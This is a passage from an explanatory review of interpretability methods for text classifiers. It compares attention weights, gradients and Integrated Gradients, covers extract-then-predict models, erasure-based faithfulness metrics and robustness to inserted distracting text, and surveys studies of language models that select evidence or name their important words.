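Suppose the first classifier relies on "3 out of 10" at the end of a film review, but its attention weights are highest on "dull" and "wooden". FRESH passes those two words to the second classifier, which learns to treat them as signs of a negative review. The extract accurately shows the words the second classifier received, but it would mislead a developer who wanted to know why the first classifier called the review negative.

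Jain and colleagues do not require the importance scores to be faithful, so the high F1 scores of FRESH do not show that attention explains the first classifier. Attention gave better extracts than gradients on SST, AG News and Evidence Inference, which means it found words that another classifier could learn from. Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiment with a word-level network had already shown that attention was useful in this way.

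The first classifier no longer makes the final prediction, but it remains part of the system. As with a jointly trained extractor, words it leaves out can still influence which ones it highlights. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that FRESH cannot explain why it selected a particular extract or how the second classifier used the extract.

### Unfamiliar sources and inserted text

*An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2022) tested classifiers on texts from sources other than their training data. It compared five ways of scoring words in a full-text classifier, including attention, and tested two extract-then-predict models, FRESH and HardKuma.

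"An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings" (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2022) unexpectedly found that explanations of full-text classifiers often had better sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores on texts from unfamiliar domains than on texts from the training domain. The paper considers this misleading and recommends comparing every score with that of randomly chosen words.

An explanation's sufficiency score can improve on unfamiliar text just because the classifier is less confident there. Sufficiency is the drop in the predicted class's probability when the classifier sees only the selected words, so smaller is better. Suppose that probability is 0.95 on a familiar review, 0.75 on its top-ranked words and 0.55 on random words. Sufficiency is then 0.20 for the explanation and 0.40 for the random words. On an unfamiliar review, the three probabilities might be 0.70,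 0.62 and 0.60, which gives scores of 0.08 and 0.10. The explanation's score has improved, but its advantage over random words has shrunk from 0.20 to 0.02.

The extract-then-predict models classified texts from unfamiliar sources about as well as models trained on full texts, but they still did worse on these texts than on texts from familiar sources.

Extraction might be more useful when someone adds irrelevant text. The added text cannot change the prediction if the extract stays the same, but in an LSTM it could change the prediction even if it gets low attention weights.

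In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested whether extracting rationales makes models more robust by inserting distracting text into the inputs for five tasks. Some of the models selected individual words and others whole sentences. Extraction showed promise as a defence, but it failed when the extractor was sensitive to the position or wording of the added text. For example, an extractor that tends to select opening sentences is easy to mislead by adding text at the start. Such a failure can be more serious than in a model that reads the full text, because the added sentence may make up most of the predictor's input.

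Training the extractor on human rationales did not always help. The rationales show which parts of an ordinary text matter, but ordinary texts rarely contain sentences written to look relevant when they are not.

An earlier result from Lei and colleagues also suggests that extraction can remove noise. They used extracts to find similar questions on AskUbuntu, a technical help forum where questions often contain long error messages. They measured mean average precision, which is higher when similar questions rank nearer the top. Their recurrent extractor scored 54.6% with about 12% of the words, compared with 53.0% for the full body of each question. However, the extractor could also select words from the titles, which scored 60.0% alone, so the gain may not come from filtering the body.

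### Why erasure scores favour different models

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores measure how a prediction changes when words are removed, but they may not be comparable across the two approaches because the models are trained on different inputs. An ordinary classifier learns from complete texts, while an extract-then-predict model's predictor normally receives only a small part of each text. If a sufficiency test gives the ordinary classifier a tenth of a review, its confidence may fall because the input is unfamiliar, even if the important words are all there. Bastings and Filippova raise this objection to every evaluation based on erasure.

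Comprehensiveness can instead disadvantage the extract-then-predict model, because the predictor receives only the text outside the extract, and this text may be much longer than its training inputs. Liu and colleagues' hotel-review predictor failed on full reviews. A large change in such a predictor's output therefore does not establish that the extract contained the missing evidence.

The full-text probability m(x) in the formulas is ambiguous for extract-then-predict models. Suppose the predictor gives "positive" a probability of 0.88 on the extract and 0.60 on the full review. If m(x) means the output of the whole model, which always predicts from the extract, then sufficiency is 0.88 − 0.88 = 0 by design. If m(x) means the predictor's output on the full review, sufficiency is 0.60 − 0.88 = −0.28. Neither figure can be compared with a sufficiency of 0.05 for an ordinary classifier.

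Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define faithfulness with two conditions that help to separate these problems. The first, agreement, requires an explanation to predict what happens when someone changes the input:

|observed change − predicted change| ≤ ξ

Here ξ is a tolerance chosen in advance. The second condition, validity, requires the model to have trained on the kind of altered input used in the test. Faithfulness is therefore relative to a set of changes to the input, such as deleting one word or masking several.

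Multiplying each attention weight by its state's class score predicts a change in the output, which a heat map of the weights alone does not directly do. In the earlier LSTM example, these products were 0.80, 0.27 and 0.09, for a total score of 1.16. Suppose all the evidence came from the third word and had spread to the other two states. The products predict that deleting the third word will lower the score by 0.09, but the score would actually fall by close to 1.16, so the explanation fails the agreement condition.

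This conclusion also depends on whether the test is valid. If the LSTM has never processed a text with a missing word, part of the fall might be caused by the gap itself. A developer then cannot tell how much of the mismatch comes from the explanation and how much from the test.

An extract-then-predict model meets both the agreement and validity conditions if experimenters change an unselected word but keep the mask fixed, because the predictor's input stays the same. If the extractor runs again on the changed text, agreement can fail because it may select different words, and validity can fail because it may not have been trained on such text.

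One remedy is to train the classifier on incomplete texts. Jethani and colleagues did this for their evaluator, and Madsen and colleagues extend the idea to the language model Steerling-8B, which is trained to restore masked tokens in texts with anywhere from none to all of their tokens masked. Because the training texts include nearly empty ones, masking a word has a defined meaning for the model.

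Random masking does not solve every problem, because deliberate masking can produce inputs that random masking would almost never create, such as a mixed review reduced to its strongest praise. The conditions also do not specify the tolerance ξ, so two evaluators could choose different values and reach opposite verdicts on the same explanation.

### The case for gradients

Researchers who judge attention by its agreement with gradients are treating gradients as the better guide to a word's importance. Bastings and Filippova ask why a developer would not use gradients directly, since gradients take into account the whole computation from the input words to the output.

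They distinguish sensitivity from saliency. Sensitivity is how much the output would change if a word's vector changed slightly, which the gradient measures. Saliency is how much the word contributed to this prediction. One way to estimate it is to multiply the gradient by the word's vector x_i:

saliency of word i = ∇f(x_i) · x_i

Suppose each word has a single number instead of a vector and the class score is 3x_1 + 0.1x_2. The gradients are 3 and 0.1, so the model is far more sensitive to the first word. If x_1 = 0.1 and x_2 = 10, multiplying each gradient by its input gives 0.3 and 1.0, so the second word contributed more to the score.

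The gradient can miss evidence when the output has levelled off. If the score rises with x up to x = 1 and then stays at 1, a word with x = 2 has a gradient of zero, although the score would be zero without it. Integrated Gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient over m steps from a baseline b, such as a blank text, to the real input:

(1/m) Σ_k ∇f(b + (k/m)(x − b)) · (x_i − b_i)

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and zero over the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives the correct contribution of 1.

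Attention's main practical advantage is that the weights are available as soon as the classifier makes its prediction. But a simple gradient requires only one additional backward pass and, in common software, one line of code. Deleting words one at a time takes more computation. A 200-word review needs 201 predictions, one for the full text and one for each deletion.

Gradients can also fail the agreement condition. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change to a word's vector, while a developer usually wants to know what would happen without the word. Madsen and colleagues point out that the gradient predicts the effect of removing the word only if the model behaves almost linearly between the two inputs, which ordinary training does not encourage. Integrated Gradients uses gradients along the whole path between the inputs, but the points along that path are not real texts. No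 word has a vector halfway between a blank and "superb", so the classifier may respond unpredictably to such a vector.

A list of word scores also cannot show how words interact. In "not good", the model may depend on the combination, but a heat map can only colour each word separately. Bastings and Filippova mention an extension of Integrated Gradients that scores pairs of words, but they still doubt that anyone can fully understand a deep network's prediction by looking only at its input words.

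They accept attention for some purposes. Researchers can study what attention heads do in a network, and attention highlights may help people complete a task. They also list extract-then-predict models among the alternatives for developers who need more than saliency scores.

### Language models that classify from selected text

A large language model can classify a text from written instructions, without training on labelled examples for the task. A developer can still use the extract-then-predict design by calling the model twice. The first call receives the full text and returns quotations that bear on the label. The second receives only the quotations and assigns the label. A program has to check that the quotations appear in the text, because the model can paraphrase or invent them.

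If the calls share no other information, the second cannot use any part of the text that the first left out. The first call can still decide on a label and then choose quotations to support it, just as a trained extractor can. The second may also use information from training that the quotations don't contain, such as facts about a well-known film whose title is quoted.

*Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* uses a similar design to predict which statutes apply to a court case, though its text selector is not a large language model. A summariser based on Sentence-BERT, a model that turns sentences into vectors, first reduces each case to at most 25 of its own sentences. A large language model then receives this extract with the text of one statute, decides whether the statute applies, and explains its answer.

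The research team compared this system with an attention model that computes a vector for each sentence of the case separately and learns separate attention weights for each statute. The attention model also supplied the three or five most probable statutes as candidates for the language model. The table gives F1 over all the predicted statutes, and for the Indian cases it covers a random sample of 1,000 from the test set.

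| Model | Indian cases, 100 statutes | European cases, 10 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Attention over the case's sentences | 0.470 | 0.774 |
| Mistral 7B, direct answer | 0.321 | 0.564 |
| Mistral 7B, lists common points first | 0.358 | 0.620 |
| GPT-4o mini, direct answer | 0.403 | 0.617 |
| GPT-4o mini, lists common points first | 0.405 | 0.615 |

The attention model did better on both datasets, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of extraction. Unlike the language models, the attention model had been trained on thousands of labelled cases. The language models were also small, and the team did not test them on the full cases. The summariser chose the same sentences for every statute, so it could drop the only sentence relevant to a particular offence.

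The team tested the attention model's explanations by erasure. Each explanation consists of the highest-weighted sentence from each of three attention heads, so it contains one to three sentences. On the Indian cases, removing these sentences eliminated 43.0% of the predictions, and 70.9% of the predictions remained when the model received only those sentences. On the European cases, the figures were 12.2% and 90.2%. The highlighted sentences were therefore often enough for the prediction but less often necessary, which the team attributes to long cases that repeat the same facts.

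These results need to be compared with the random baseline that Chrysostomou and Aletras recommended. If three random sentences from a European case also preserved most predictions, 90.2% would be weak evidence for the attention weights. The model was also trained on cases averaging more than 50 sentences, so its response to a single sentence may not be reliable.

The team measured only the plausibility of the language models' written explanations. Its own members rated a sample on a scale from 0 to 2, and the averages ranged from 1.71 to 1.95. They rated explanations only for correct predictions, so the scores don't show how persuasive the models are when they are wrong. They also didn't check whether the facts mentioned in an explanation had affected the answer.

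### Language models that name their important words

The alternative is for the model to read the whole text, classify it and then identify the words that mattered. *X-Troll* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this design to detect social media accounts that take part in state-sponsored campaigns. A language model with additional trained components reads an account's posts and classifies the account. A separate selector then uses the posts and the label to pick a few tokens, which another component turns into a written explanation.

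The explanation can draw only on the selected tokens, but the classifier bases its prediction on the full series of posts, weighted by attention. The design therefore does not guarantee that the selected tokens were the ones that mattered to the prediction, even if the written explanation describes them accurately.

In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) asked two language models, Tulu-2 7B and 13B, to classify a text and then name the single most important word. In a new conversation, they replaced that word with a marker meaning "redacted" and asked for the classification again. They counted the explanation as faithful if the classification changed.

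They then trained the models to give better explanations. To create the training data, they redacted each word of a text in turn and found the one whose redaction most lowered the probability of the model's own answer. The model learned to name that word. The table shows how often redacting the named word changed the answer, before and after this training.

| Model | Sentiment of tweets | SNLI | AG News |
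|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-2 7B, before | 12.0% | 19.9% | 24.8% |
| Tulu-2 7B, after | 30.0% | 45.7% | 19.9% |
| Tulu-2 13B, before | 14.0% | 17.7% | 18.5% |
| Tulu-2 13B, after | 25.5% | 29.9% | 28.1% |

The low figures partly reflect the test, because many texts have no decisive word, meaning a single word whose redaction would change the model's answer. In a sample of 1,000 tweets, redacting the most influential word, as identified by the search, changed the 7B model's answer only 34.2% of the time. With two possible labels, if redacting any single word would change the answer, redacting the most influential one would too. No choice of word could therefore have scored higher on that sample. Using 34.2% as the share of tweets with a decisive word, the untrained 7B model named one in roughly a third of those tweets, and the trained model did so in almost nine out of ten. These shares are approximate,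 since the figures come from different tweets and training also changed the model.

When the models could name as many words as they liked, training raised the score on tweets from 21.6% to 45.1% for the 7B model and from 23.4% to 43.5% for the 13B model. Learning to name important words in tweets also raised the 13B model's scores on other tasks, by 7.2 percentage points on SNLI and 4.4 on AG News. Training on the correct labels alone brought little or no improvement, so better classification did not by itself produce more faithful explanations.

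The test still has the weakness of other erasure tests. A redaction marker may act as a cue that the hidden word was a name or an offensive word, and the model's answer could change for that reason. An explanation also gets no credit for naming one of two words when either alone is enough for the prediction.

Training a classifier to give better explanations could also make it less accurate. On AG News, one of the three explanation formats that Doi and colleagues used in training lowered the 7B model's accuracy from 75.0% to 53.2% and the 13B model's from 81.5% to 59.7%, although they report no significant loss of accuracy.
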